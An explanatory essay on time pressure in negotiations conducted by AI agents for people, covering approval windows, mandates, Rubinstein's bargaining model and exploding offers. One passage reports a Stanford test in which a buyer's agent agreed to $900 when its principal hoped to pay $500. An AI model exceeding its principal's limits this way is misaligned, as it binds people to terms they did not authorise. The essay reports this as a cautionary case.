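# Time pressure in negotiations between people represented by AI agents

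## Where does time pressure come from when AI agents negotiate for people?

Companies now use AI agents to bargain over prices and contract terms, and some consumers have begun to let agents pay for purchases. An agent here is an AI system that exchanges offers on somebody's behalf, whether or not it can close the deal. The principal is the person or firm it negotiates for, who bears the result. The counterpart is the other side, which can be a person, a firm or an agent acting for either. Agents can trade offers in seconds, but a principal may need an afternoon to read and properly judge terms that two agents reached in a minute and a half.

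Whether that difference hurts anyone depends on where the time pressure comes from. The example below, including its figures, is invented to illustrate this.

### The oven lease

The owner of a small bakery wants to lease an oven for three years. Her agent negotiates with the agent of a leasing firm. If the talks fail, she can have her old oven repaired, which is as good to her as a new lease at $700 a month, and the firm can lease the oven to another customer for $500 a month. These fallbacks are the two sides' outside options, often called BATNAs ("best alternatives to a negotiated agreement"). Any rent between $500 and $700 leaves both sides better off than their fallbacks. The surplus, which is the deal's total gain over both outside options, is $200 a month, or $7,200 over the 36 months. The agents settle on $620 after 90 seconds, so the bakery gets $2,880 of the surplus and the firm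 gets $4,320.

The lease has 4,800 words. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies and estimated that people silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, the owner needs about 20 minutes to read the lease once. Judging it takes longer, because contracts are slower to read than most non-fiction and she may also want to check the repair quote again or ask her accountant about the early termination clause.

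The offer lapses 10 minutes after the agents settle. If she opens the message at once, she is halfway through the contract when the time runs out. If she has her hands in dough for the first seven minutes, she has three minutes left, enough for about 720 words. The time between a principal's first sight of the terms and the offer's expiry is the approval window. Suppose an offer stays open for *T* minutes after the agents settle, the owner first looks at it after *d* minutes, and judging it takes her *J* minutes. Her approval window is *T* − *d*, and she can finish only if

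*T* − *d* ≥ *J*.

With *T* = 10 and *J* = 20 she cannot finish even if *d* is zero.

That condition does not include the 90 seconds. The speed gap, which is the difference between the time an agent needs to reach terms and the time its principal needs to judge them, is at least 18 and a half minutes here. But if the offer stood until next week, the gap would do the owner no harm, and she would have saved herself the haggling. Fast agents do have an indirect effect, though. If she had bargained by e-mail for two weeks, she would have seen the terms one at a time and done much of the judging along the way. When agents bargain for her, she may have to do all of it at the end, so *J* is larger when the clock starts.

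### What the agent may do alone

In the oven lease, the agent negotiates and the principal approves, which is one of three arrangements. In a more cautious one, the agent only advises. The owner would send each offer herself, perhaps after her agent told her that $620 is high for this model, so her side of the talks would move at her pace. In the least cautious one, the agent closes the deal alone under a mandate, which is authority given in advance with limits on what the agent may agree to. For example, the owner might authorise any three-year lease below $650 a month with servicing included.

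A mandate removes the approval window. The person decides what she will accept before the talks, when nobody is rushing her, but she then has to foresee what will matter in a contract that does not exist yet. With a lease, she will think of the rent but may well not think of the fee for ending it early.

Agents also have to stay within the limits they are given. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a test negotiation over an iPhone that normally cost about $1,000. The buyer hoped to spend $500, but the buyer's agent agreed to $900. The models in that research are well over a year old, and the failure may be rarer today. Still, the case shows the difference between a wish, which an agent can weigh against other considerations, and a cap, which it cannot exceed.

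Firms can move from one arrangement to another as they gain confidence. Vladimir Keil, chief executive of Lio, a start-up that sells purchasing agents to large companies, described this progression in an October 2026 podcast, which 鲍 wrote up in *a16z对话*. Keil said no customer starts with a fully autonomous negotiator. On purchases of $10,000 or $20,000, the agent drafts a move for each round, and an employee checks it before it goes out. As trust grows, customers let the agent settle alone, first for thousands of dollars and later for tens or hundreds of thousands. People still negotiate supply contracts worth hundreds of millions, with advice from the system. If a supplier asks for 10% more because oil has risen 10%, the system can show them that oil-based material makes up only 30% of the part. This is a vendor's account of its own product, so it is better evidence of how such tools are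 sold than of how well they work. Approval at every round is still useful because it restores some of the gradual reading that people lose when they see only a finished contract, but it limits the talks to the employee's speed.

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on how much people want to hand over to AI agents. In the experiment, 243 people played three bargaining games each, in groups of three, trading coloured chips whose value to each player was private. Each game offered a different kind of AI help, and players decided at every turn whether to use it. An Advisor recommended a move that the player could accept or revise, a Coach commented on a move the player had already drafted, and a Delegate made the move itself, which the player could not veto. All three ran on the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

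When asked which they would want in future games, 44% of participants chose the Advisor and 19% chose the Delegate, but groups did best in the games with a Delegate. All-human groups had captured about 54% of the largest possible surplus. Access to the Delegate added 8.4 percentage points, the Coach 2.6 and the Advisor 0.6. This is weak evidence that delegation increases the surplus groups capture, because the Delegate's lead was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, and the all-human figure came from an earlier experiment.

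A more reliable result is that players used the agent more for making offers than for answering them. In the Delegate games, they used it for 49% of the offers they made but only 26% of their answers to other people's offers. The same gap appeared with the Advisor and the Coach. People seem more willing to let software propose a deal than accept one, and the arrangement in the oven lease divides the work roughly this way.

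In this experiment, the agent was the slow party, taking 10.6 seconds on average to respond. Zhu and colleagues rejected a slightly stronger model because it took more than 40 seconds, which was impractical in a live game. But a chip trade fits on one line, so the players had nothing long to read and never faced the bakery owner's problem.

### Where such agents are in use

AI negotiation is furthest along in procurement, the buying that firms do from their suppliers. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone run AI negotiators at scale and are bound by the resulting contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026). Vertice (2026), which sells an agent for negotiating software purchases, reports more than 4,000 negotiations covering $500 million of spending, or about $125,000 each. Nobody used to bargain over many of the smaller deals. Keil said that large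 companies ignored purchases under $50,000 because they lacked staff, and would often pay a $40,000 bill without arguing. If that is right, even a mediocre agent is better than no negotiation, but a firm without the staff to negotiate a contract may also lack the staff to read it.

Negotiation between AI agents will probably become more common. In a survey by Visa (2026) and the polling company Morning Consult in January and February, 53% of 512 US business decision-makers said they would let AI agents negotiate prices or terms directly with other agents.

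So far, consumers' agents mostly search, fill a basket and pay, and do less bargaining. Meta's Muse prepares purchases for the user's approval. On November 13, 2026, OpenAI launched a way for its agents to pay by card, at first for subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan in the United States. Each purchase requires a security check, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Steele (2026) writes in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and the total, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan. Steele also quotes OpenAI's expectation that users will in time "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within preset spending limits, categories or periods, which would be a mandate.

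AI shopping volumes are small for now, and the results are mixed. AI assistants bring in less than 1% of retailers' web traffic, according to a Bain analysis cited in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026). Wahba also reports a trial in which Visa sent 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the shopping trips ended in a purchase or a suggestion that suited the shopper. Some sellers also don't want agents shopping on their sites. Amazon, for example, blocked Muse almost immediately.

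How willing are consumers to let an agent finish a purchase? The answer moves a good deal with the wording of the question.

- Of the 2,000 US adults in Visa's survey, 58% were comfortable with AI comparing prices and 38% with AI completing a purchase. But 60% would not let it spend any amount without their approval.
- The payment company Ecommpay asked 1,750 consumers in five European countries what they wanted, which is a harder test than comfort. Only 13.9% wanted an agent to complete purchases even with their approval, as Salivio (2026), in *Half of consumers mistrust AI agents with card details*, reports.
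- About one consumer in ten trusts an agent to complete transactions without approval, in an Accenture study that Hale (2026), in *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent*, covers.

Reluctance may be growing, at least for gifts. According to *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (Sataua, 2026), Bank of America found that 72% of Americans did not plan to use AI for their holiday shopping in 2026, up from 49% the year before. Gifts are an unusual case, since 37% of those who did not plan to use AI said it takes away the personal side of giving, a concern that is less relevant to buying an oven. Visa and Ecommpay also have a commercial interest in agents that make payments. Even so, in all the surveys, few people want to give up final approval. As long as that holds, most consumers who use an agent will, like the bakery owner, have to decide on a finished deal in whatever time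 the offer leaves.

### Four sources of pressure

Why does the owner have to decide in 10 minutes? There are four possible reasons, and more than one can apply at once.

Time pressure may come from a real external deadline, a date that neither side set and neither can move. Suppose a baker who is negotiating to rent an oven has promised to supply a school with bread from the first of next month, and her old oven cannot manage the volume. An oven that arrives on the second is too late, however low the rent. Such a deadline can be severe, but it falls on a particular day and hardly ever 10 minutes after two agents finish talking.

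Delay can also cost money without a deadline. Suppose the old oven spoils $60 worth of bread each day until she repairs or replaces it. She can weigh that loss against what she might learn by waiting. Spread evenly over 24 hours, it comes to about 42 cents for the extra 10 minutes she needs to finish reading, while a bad clause could wipe out her $2,880 share of the surplus. Even a full day's delay to consult her accountant might be worth the $60. A month's delay would cost $1,800, a serious expense.

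The third source is an expiry time that the counterpart chose. This is the binding limit in the oven lease, where the leasing firm's agent set the 10-minute expiry. The agent may have had a decent reason, such as the firm having one oven left at that rent and three other customers bargaining for it, or its lender having quoted a rate that changes during the day. But if the firm would gladly sign the same lease tomorrow, the expiry doesn't protect the firm, and its main effect is to make her decide based on half a contract.

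Pressure can also come from the owner's own side. Her agent, or the platform it runs on, can send a notification with a countdown, repeat it every two minutes, and put a large "approve" button above a summary that calls the terms excellent. A platform that earns a fee on each signed lease has a motive to do this even when the offer is good for a month. She is also less likely to be on her guard, because the message comes from the system that is supposed to be helping her. Prompts become a problem when they make an offer seem more urgent than it is. An alert that reaches her at once and shows the true expiry time is useful, because it reduces *d* and so lengthens her approval window.

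The four sources of time pressure are likely to look much the same on her phone, but one way to tell them apart is to ask what would happen if she took another day. The school's date would stay the same, and the leasing firm could not change it. Another day with the failing oven would cost her $60. The firm could remove the expiry with one message, and her agent could have asked it to do so during the original 90 seconds. She could ignore the platform's reminders without losing anything.

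These sources of pressure can also strengthen one another. If a leasing firm's agent learns about the school contract, the firm knows that she cannot shop around for long, and a short expiry will put more pressure on her than on a bakery with a working oven. The firm might not even need the expiry. If each day of talks costs her $60 and costs the firm almost nothing, the firm can hold out for a higher rent simply by negotiating slowly.

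## Why does the more patient side get the better deal?

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published the standard model of the advantage a side like the leasing firm gains from being able to wait. The model gives each side's share of the surplus when both dislike waiting. With a small change, it also covers talks in which one side answers in a minute and the other in half an hour.

### Rubinstein's game

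In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982), two players take turns proposing how to split a pie. Here, the pie is the $200 a month that the oven lease creates beyond what both sides would get from their fallbacks, and the firm proposes first. The bakery owner can accept or make a counteroffer one round later. The firm can then accept or counter in the same way, with no limit on the number of rounds. Each side cares only about how much it gets and when.

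A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a gain is worth if it comes one round later. If the owner's is 0.95, then $100 next round is worth $95 to her now. The firm's discount factor is *d*₁ and the owner's is *d*₂.

Let *x* be the share the firm asks for on its turn, and *y* the share the owner asks for on hers. The firm wants to leave her as little as she will accept. By refusing, she could get *y* a round later, which is worth *d*₂*y* to her now, so the firm leaves her exactly that:

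1 − *x* = *d*₂*y*

On her turn, the owner makes the same calculation about the firm, which could refuse and get *x* a round later:

1 − *y* = *d*₁*x*

Substituting the second equation into the first gives *x* = 1 − *d*₂(1 − *d*₁*x*), and solving for *x* gives the first proposer's share:

*x* = (1 − *d*₂) / (1 − *d*₁*d*₂)

Suppose the firm's discount factor is 0.99 and the owner's is 0.95. The firm gets 0.05 / 0.0595, or 84% of the surplus, and the rent is $668. That leaves the owner $31.93 a month. If she refused, she could get $33.61 a round later, but that is worth $31.93 to her now, so she gains nothing by refusing. If the two swap discount factors, the firm gets only 17% and the rent falls to $534. If both have a discount factor of 0.95, the firm gets 51%, slightly more than half because it goes first. This advantage disappears as the rounds get shorter.

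Osborne and Rubinstein (2005), in *Modeling Bargaining*, prove that no other pair of strategies is an equilibrium. Let *M* be the most that the firm can get in any equilibrium when it proposes, and *m* the least that the owner can get when she does. The owner never has to take less than *d*₂*m*, so *M* is at most 1 − *d*₂*m*. The firm always accepts more than *d*₁*M*, so *m* is at least 1 − *d*₁*M*. Together, these limits prevent *M* from exceeding the formula's value. A mirror-image argument shows that the firm's worst equilibrium share cannot fall below that value, so only one split is possible.

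In this model, the first offer already reflects how much each side would lose if it were refused, and the other side accepts it at once. Time pressure may therefore strongly affect the terms of a deal even when two agents close it in 90 seconds.

The more patient side can get well over half even when both sides' waiting costs are small. With discount factors of 0.9999 and 0.9995, it gets 83% if it goes first. Muthoo (1999) writes in *The Rubinstein Model* that bargaining power depends on the relative size of the two sides' haggling costs, not their absolute size.

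The failing oven fits another version of the game, in which each round costs each side a fixed sum. Rubinstein's result is harsher here: the side with the lower cost gets the whole surplus if it proposes first, and all but an amount equal to its own cost per round if it proposes second. Suppose there is one round a day, and each day costs the bakery $60 and the firm $5. The firm gets the full $7,200 surplus if it makes the first offer, and $7,195 if the owner does. The firm would still get the full $7,200 by proposing first if its cost were $59 a day. Because a one-dollar difference in costs can decide who gets nearly all the surplus, the model is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

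### A minute against half an hour

Rubinstein's rounds all have the same length. To allow for different speeds, suppose the firm takes time *T*₁ to make a counteroffer after refusing an offer, and the owner takes *T*₂. Suppose also that they discount the future at continuous rates *r*₁ and *r*₂, so a gain delayed by *t* keeps a fraction e^(−*rt*) of its value.

If the owner refuses, the next offer comes *T*₂ later, so her discount factor for that decision is *d*₂ = e^(−*r*₂*T*₂). The firm's is *d*₁ = e^(−*r*₁*T*₁). The two equations above still hold, and so does the formula. When the delays are short, 1 − e^(−*rT*) is very close to *rT*, and the firm's share tends to

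*r*₂*T*₂ / (*r*₁*T*₁ + *r*₂*T*₂)

The firm also has to wait while the owner thinks, but only her own delay weakens her, because she must decide whether refusing is worth the wait. If both sides become twice as fast, or twice as impatient, the split stays the same, which agrees with Muthoo's point that only the two sides' relative losses from waiting matter.

Suppose the firm's agent counters in 1 minute, while the owner takes 30 minutes because she reads every offer herself. If they discount at the same rate, the firm gets 30/31 of the surplus, or 97%. The rent is about $694, and the owner gains $232 over the whole lease. If both sides took 1 minute, she would gain $3,600.

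### Why 97% is hard to believe

At a discount rate of 10% a year, delaying the entire $7,200 surplus by 30 minutes costs about 4 cents. In the model's split, the owner's half-hour wait for her small share costs her as much as the firm's one-minute wait for its large share costs the firm, about 0.13 cents each. A real bakery owner would not give up more than $3,300 because of a difference too small to show up in either side's accounts. She would refuse, go back to work and see whether the firm improved its offer.

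The calculation also relies on several assumptions:

- Both sides know each other's discount rates and response times.
- Both reason correctly through an unlimited number of rounds and act on differences of a fraction of a cent.
- Neither side minds an unfair split. An owner who would rather repair her old oven than accept 3% of the gain is outside the model.
- Response times are fixed. In practice, she could answer the next offer in two minutes if she saw that slowness was costing her money.
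- There is no deadline and no rival offer.
- The two sides take strict turns.

The last assumption can be relaxed to some extent. Mao (2015), in *Subgame Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model with Deterministic Procedures*, proves that the game still has a single equilibrium when the turns follow any other fixed pattern. But the pattern affects who gets what. Osborne and Rubinstein show that if only one side can make offers, that side gets the entire pie, however impatient it is. This is a reason to be wary of an app that lets the owner approve or decline a deal but not counter it, because she would depend entirely on her agent to make offers.

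The response-time effect is more plausible when a deal could fall through within minutes. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any half hour that the manufacturer withdraws the oven, which would end the deal for both sides. If the owner stands to gain $3,600, a 30-minute pause gives her an expected loss of $72, enough to affect what she accepts. If the risk is instead that another customer takes the last oven at a similar rent, the firm loses little from a pause, and its advantage is even larger.

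### What a mandate changes

The owner can remove the speed difference by giving her agent a mandate. If it can then counter in one minute, like the firm's agent, the formula predicts an even split and a rent of $600. In theory, she gains $3,368 over the lease. But she no longer sees the early termination fee before the lease binds her, and the agent's implied patience may differ from hers.

The mandate's gain is doubtful for the reasons above, but the cost of a bad clause is clear. If being slow costs $200 rather than $3,368, a 10% chance of overlooking a $2,500 fee makes the mandate a net loss, because the expected cost of the fee is $250.

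She may not have to choose, though. Suppose her agent is free to make offers and counteroffers, but she must approve any deal, which takes an hour. That hour follows every possible agreement, whether the agents settle in the first round or the tenth, so it reduces the value of all of them in the same proportion. It therefore cancels out of both equations and leaves the split unchanged, as long as she discounts at a constant rate and nearly always approves. Under those conditions, the model lets her keep the final say without the loss of bargaining power that comes from approving every move.

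### When needing approval helps

Final approval might even strengthen her position. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and conflict, argued in 1956 that a negotiator can gain by having less freedom to agree. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, credit him with first clarifying the idea. For example, a government whose legislature must ratify a treaty can truthfully tell the other side that the legislature would reject it if the government conceded more. If the other side still prefers the treaty on those terms to no treaty, it has to stop pressing for more.

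Suppose the bakery in the oven example belongs to a chain whose finance office rejects any lease above $560 a month. At that rent, the firm would earn $60 a month more than from its other customer. If the firm believes the limit is real, it should accept $560, since asking for $600 would only bring a refusal.

A bakery owner who approves her own agent's deals is in a weaker position. She can say she will refuse anything above $560, but at $600 she would still be $100 a month better off than with the repair. The firm knows this and can wait for her to give in. Schelling's argument applies only if the approver would really refuse, perhaps because someone else set the budget or because changing the limit takes longer than the talks can last. A spending cap in the agent's software could also work if the firm's agent can verify it and the owner can't easily raise it.

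Both sides can also limit their own ability to concede. If the firm's lender must approve any rent below $640 and refuses, there is no deal and the whole surplus is lost.

Slow approval can hurt or help the owner. If she has to approve every move and has no firm limit, the counterpart learns only that each refusal will delay her by half an hour. Approval helps her when it comes once, at the end, and the counterpart has good reason to believe that a bad deal will fail. The counterpart must also want this particular deal, because a firm with three other customers waiting can lease the oven to one of them instead.

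### How far a rival quote protects the slow side

An outside option limits how much the owner can lose by being slow. So far, the pie has been the gain over the two sides' fallbacks, the repaired oven and the firm's other customer, assuming each side relies on its fallback during the talks. Suppose a second leasing firm now quotes her $640 for the same oven and holds the quote for a month. The first firm can then charge at most $640 instead of $694, because she would leave if it asked for more. She gets at least $60 of the $200, or 30%, however slowly she answers.

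If the talks were heading for $600 anyway, the quote would make no difference. Osborne and Rubinstein set an exercise showing that outside options worth less than the players would get from bargaining do not change the outcome. In the model, the other side ignores a threat to leave for something worse because it is not credible. This result differs from the common advice that any improvement in a fallback brings a better deal.

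An outside option can backfire when the two sides don't know each other's values. *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (Wickelgren, 2009) presents a model in which being able to stop bargaining and sell on the open market can leave a seller worse off, because it limits how far a buyer who places a low value on the good can use delay. This is a special case, and a firm quote from a rival is still the bakery owner's simplest protection. She doesn't need to be fast to benefit from it, as long as the quote lasts longer than she needs to decide.

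### Does patience pay in the laboratory?

A fair test of the model needs delays long enough for people to care about, but laboratory sessions last only an hour or two. Most experimenters have therefore imitated delay by shrinking the amount to be divided after each refusal or by adding a risk that the game ends. *Bargaining and Time Preferences* (Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2020) reviews several early experiments, which gave the theory little support. In one, by Zwick, Rapoport and Howard, opening demands averaged the same whether the risk of a breakdown after a refusal was 1 in 10 or 5 in 6. Binmore, Swierzbinski and Tomlinson found some support for the model, but only after participants had practiced at length against a robot.

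Manzini (2001), in *Time Preferences*, used real delays. She first measured how much each participant discounted later payments. Pairs then played a two-round game in which an immediate agreement paid out the next day and a later one after a month. The first proposers knew their opponents' discount factors, yet their opening offers were essentially unrelated to them. Participants did care when they were paid, but delay affected how they bargained only when it reduced the sum of money instead of postponing the payment.

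In *Patience Is Power*, Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024) got a different result by separating the pace of bargaining from the date of payment. In their experiment, 348 students at the University of California, Irvine, bargained in pairs over $50. Offers followed one another quickly, but each refusal delayed the eventual payment by a week for some players and a month for others. The researchers assigned these delays at random and told both players about them, so on average the two groups differed only in how long a refusal delayed their payment. Each refusal also brought a 25% chance that the game ended with nothing for either player. Everyone played ten games, one of which counted for payment.

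In games between a weekly player and a monthly player, weekly players opened by asking for an average of 54.1% of the pie, and monthly players for 52.1%. In the last five games, the gap grew to 3.2 percentage points, or $1.60. The difference was statistically clear and also appeared among accepted proposals. But about half of all opening proposals were even splits.

The researchers ran two more versions. In one, they added a week's delay to every payment, including payments for immediate agreements, and the two groups' average demands became identical, at 53.2%. In the other, both players lost a week per refusal, but only one had the extra week's delay at the start. Players with the extra week asked for 53.3% and their opponents for 51.9%, although under constant discounting the extra week should not matter, because it is the same whenever the two agree. Kim and colleagues attribute this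 to present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to money available right now. A player who can't be paid today anyway has less reason to settle quickly, and opponents seem to expect this. Fairness could also explain part of the gap, since an even split is less equal when one player gets the money a week later.

Manzini may have found no effect because she relied on her participants' natural patience, while Kim and colleagues assigned a difference in patience that both players could see. Kim and colleagues also measured the natural patience of some of their participants, and it barely predicted their demands. This suggests that what the other side believes about a negotiator's patience matters more than the patience itself. If the bakery owner's agent mentions the school contract, that may hurt her more than her actual hurry does.

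*Discounting in finite-time bargaining experiments* (Heggedal and McKay, 2024) compared three ways of making delay costly in games with two or three rounds. A last round makes the theory's predictions extreme. In a two-round game, the responder can claim everything in the second round, so the first offer should equal the responder's discount factor. In a three-round game, the first proposer also moves last, so the first offer should be small.

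| Cost of a refusal | Rounds | Predicted first offer (% of pie) | Average first offer (% of pie) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pie shrinks, responder's discount factor 0.4 | 3 | 16 | 43.4 |
| Pie shrinks, responder's discount factor 0.4 | 2 | 40 | 42.3 |
| Pie shrinks, responder's discount factor 0.6 | 2 | 60 | 45.4 |
| Payment delayed, a month for the responder | 3 | 10.9 | 44.5 |
| Payment delayed, a month for the responder | 2 | 83.6 | 46.4 |
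| Payment delayed, a week for the responder | 2 | 87.0 | 49.5 |
| A real week between rounds | 3 | 9.5 | 44.4 |
| A real week between rounds | 2 | 89.3 | 45.6 |

Predicted offers range from about 10% to 89%, but average offers stayed between 42% and 50%. Making the responder more patient raised offers slightly, and the effect was statistically significant in only some of the tests. The games with a real week between rounds most resemble an actual negotiation, but they are the weakest evidence here. They were played online for $5 a game, and so many players dropped out that the researchers had to fill in many responses automatically.

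The Irvine experiment found a small effect, but the theory also predicts a small effect under the experiment's conditions. Heggedal and McKay's participants valued money a week away at 87% of its face value, and money a month away at 83.6%. Combined with the 25% risk of termination, these figures imply opening demands of roughly 63% for weekly players and 59% for monthly ones. The actual gap was two or three points, not far below the predicted four, although both groups asked for less than the model predicts. The shared risk of ending with nothing made the two groups more alike, so the experiment could not have produced anything like 97%. It does support the direction of the effect, at least among people who can see who is in more of a hurry.

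### What a slow reply tells the other side

In the response-time formula, being slow is only a disadvantage. On eBay, where buyers and sellers can haggle by message, the other side can also learn something from a delay. *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining* (Fong and Waisman, 2025) studied these exchanges, and Kellogg Insight summarises the results in *In Price Negotiations, Every Second Counts*. When a seller took twice as long as average to make a counteroffer, the buyer was 6.3% less likely to counter, and the chance of a sale fell by 4.4%. But when the item did sell, it went for more. Waisman's explanation is that a buyer who answers quickly reveals that they value the item a lot, while a long delay suggests they won't pay much.

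Laboratory research that Ian Krajbich co-authored suggests the same. Buyers reject an offer more slowly when they are giving up a larger gain, so a seller can estimate how much a buyer values the item from how long the buyer takes to say no.

An agent that answers every offer in two seconds removes this clue, but an agent that sometimes has to consult its principal may create a new one. Suppose the bakery's agent has a mandate to accept any rent below $650 and must ask the owner about anything higher. It will answer an offer of $640 in seconds and an offer of $660 after an hour. A firm that tries a few rents can work out the limit, and then has little reason to offer less than $649. The agent could hide the limit by waiting an hour before every reply, but it would then lose the speed that the mandate was meant to provide.

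## How do exploding offers work, and do agents make them stronger or weaker?

In Rubinstein's game, a player who refuses an offer loses time but can go on bargaining. An exploding offer is harsher because it expires before its recipient can see or compare the alternatives, and a recipient who lets it lapse may never get it back. The leasing firm's 10-minute offer is an exploding offer unless the bakery owner can get a rival quote in that time.

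### What an expiry is worth to each side

Suppose the firm now offers the oven at $640 a month, which is worth $60 a month more to the owner than repairing her old one. A rival firm will send her a quote tomorrow. It could be worth anything from $0 to $100 a month to her, with every amount equally likely.

If the first offer stays open until then, she can pick the better of the two. The rival quote has a 60% chance of being worse, which leaves her with $60, and a 40% chance of being better, in which case it is worth $80 on average. Her expected gain is

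0.6 × $60 + 0.4 × $80 = $68

If the first offer expires tonight, she must choose between a guaranteed $60 and a quote worth $50 on average. She will probably take the $60, so the expiry costs her $8 a month. That $8 is the option value of an open offer, which is how much she gains from being able to look around while the offer is still available.

The firm can also use the expiry to raise the rent to just under $650, because the owner would accept anything worth more than $50 to her. Without an expiry, it would have to compete with the rival quote. Its other customer pays $500, so if the owner takes an open offer worth *x* to her, the firm earns an extra 200 − *x* a month. The chance that she takes it is *x*%. The firm's expected gain, (200 − *x*) × *x*/100, is highest when *x* is 100, which means a rent of $600. Setting an expiry therefore raises the rent by about $50 a month, or $1,800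 over the lease. This assumes that the firm knows roughly what its rivals charge and that the owner believes the deadline.

A deadline removes little option value when the offer is excellent. For an offer worth *x*, with *x* at least 50, the option value is (100 − *x*)²/200, which is $12.50 for an offer worth $50 but only 50 cents for one worth $90. The owner can safely accept an excellent offer in a hurry if she knows that it is excellent, but she may not know that if she has read only half the contract.

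### What an agent changes

An agent can ask several firms for quotes at once. If the owner's agent collects three such rival quotes before the first offer expires, she can choose from four offers, and the best is worth about $78 on average. The first firm gets the lease only if all three rival quotes are worse, which has a 0.6³, or 22%, chance of happening. The first offer's deadline no longer matters because she can compare all four offers before it passes.

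The agent helps even if the offer expires before other quotes arrive. If it can get three quotes tomorrow, refusing tonight is worth $75 on average instead of $50, and the firm has to lower its price to about $625 to get a quick acceptance. But the owner's side has to be willing to refuse, and an agent that favours the first proposal it receives, as some models do, would waste this advantage.

Agents also make very short expiry times practical. A firm can expect an agent to answer in five seconds, which no salesperson could expect of a customer. If rival firms' agents need 30 seconds to price an oven, a five-second offer prevents comparison as effectively as an overnight deadline used to. A seller that wants to avoid comparison therefore has a reason to make its offers expire just before its rivals can respond.

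The need for approval adds to the problem. Suppose the agent has gathered all four offers, each lasts 10 minutes, and the owner has a 75% chance of deciding in time. If she doesn't, she repairs the old oven and gains nothing. Her expected gain is 0.75 × $78, or about $59, slightly less than she would get from a single $60 offer open until the evening. A mandate would let the agent accept in time, at the risk of binding her to a clause she hasn't read. Agents therefore weaken exploding offers when principals can delegate acceptance, but may strengthen them otherwise.

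### When a seller gains by discouraging comparison

In the example above, the firm knew its offer was worth $60 to the owner. Sellers usually don't know how much a customer likes the product, so an expiring offer can also lose them sales. A customer who likes the product only moderately may leave, find nothing better, and be unable to come back and buy it.

*Search Deterrence* (Armstrong and Zhou, 2013) works out when the extra immediate sales outweigh these losses. In its model, a customer learns what the product is worth to her on her first visit and has to spend time or money to discover her alternative. With an open price, she buys at once only if her gain from buying is so large that looking further isn't worth the time or money. With an exploding offer, a smaller gain is enough, because it only has to exceed what she expects to gain from the alternative after subtracting what she spends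 looking for it.

In one of their examples, rescaled here to run from 0 to 100, customers value the product and the alternative at random amounts in that range and pay about 5.6 to search. With an open price, a customer buys at once only if the product is worth at least 67 more to her than its price, but with an exploding offer 44 is enough. The seller's best price is 27.8 in both cases, and its sales and profit are also the same. With an open price, 80% of buyers look elsewhere first. With an exploding offer none do, and consumers as a whole are about 6% worse off.

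In this example, the expiry hurts customers without helping the seller. Armstrong and Zhou prove that exploding offers raise profit if high valuations are more common than low ones, and that an open price does at least as well if low valuations are more common. *Exploding Offers*, a theoretical paper by Lippman and Mamer, finds no general rule for when a short-lived offer is more likely to be accepted.

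Milder tactics raise profit more reliably. In the same example, the seller can charge 27.8 to customers who buy at once and 39.9 to those who come back, which raises its profit by 13% and costs consumers 2%. A deposit of about 8.3 to hold the price is equally profitable and costs consumers about twice as much. Armstrong and Zhou cite real examples of both tactics from a sociologist who joined sales teams. A home improvement company offered a "first call discount", and a kitchen company asked for £50 to hold a price.

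Those results assume that the seller can commit to what it will charge later. If it can't, it can charge a returning customer more, because her return reveals that she found nothing better. If the return trip cost her $5, the seller can add $4 to the price she expected and she will still pay. She can foresee this, so she expects a higher price, but the seller can then add to that too. The only stable outcome is that nobody comes back, so every offer is in effect an exploding offer.

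In the model, this happens even if the cost of returning is tiny, so an agent that can return for a fraction of a cent wouldn't escape it. That result seems about as unrealistic as the 97% split in the response-time model. When returning is free, the seller in Armstrong and Zhou's example charges returning customers 14% more, which may be a better guide to what agents will face. A seller can also avoid the problem by committing to a maximum price, as a shop does with a price tag.

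All these tactics require the seller to recognise a returning customer, which a website with tracking software can often do but a supermarket can't. An agent might avoid being recognised by asking for a new quote without identifying its principal, although a leasing firm will want to know who is leasing the oven before it signs.

Sellers as a group may not benefit from discouraging comparison. Armstrong and Zhou add a second seller to their model and assume that buyers' valuations are evenly spread. Each seller then has a reason to do this, but when both do, they usually earn less than if they had left their prices open. Buyers also pay higher prices and get products that suit them less well.

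If agents make it easier to compare offers, sellers may respond by making it harder again. Armstrong and Zhou describe a model by Ellison and Wolitzky in which, when searching becomes inherently easier, sellers add obstacles of their own, such as more confusing tariffs, until prices return to their original level. Expiry times of a few seconds would be an obvious obstacle to add. Sellers in real markets may not cancel the gain so exactly, but customers may not keep all the benefit of faster search.

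### What happens when everyone can make exploding offers

Niederle and Roth (2009), in *Market Culture*, studied how exploding offers affect a whole market by creating a small job market in the laboratory. Students at Harvard Business School played five firms, with qualities from 1 to 5, and six applicants, with qualities from 1 to 6. When a firm and an applicant matched, each earned points equal to the product of their qualities, at 10 cents per point. Anyone left unmatched earned nothing, and there were no wages to negotiate.

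Each market lasted nine periods. In periods 1, 4 and 7, every applicant received a random score from 1 to 10, and the sum of the three scores decided the applicants' final ranking. Firms saw all the scores, while applicants saw only their own. A firm that hired in period 1 had to guess who would rank highest. The total payoff was highest if everyone waited until period 7.

A firm without a match could make one offer per period. An applicant had to accept an exploding offer in the same period or lose it, but could hold one open offer at a time until the end. Niederle and Roth compared three sets of rules over 19 sessions of 20 markets each. The table shows the share of markets in which the first lasting acceptance came after one, two or three scores. It covers only the last five markets of each session, when participants had experience.

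| Rules | After one score | After two scores | After all three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding offers allowed, acceptance binding | 71% | 29% | 0% |
| Open offers only, acceptance binding | 0% | 23% | 77% |
| Exploding offers allowed, applicant can back out for one point | 30% | 10% | 60% |

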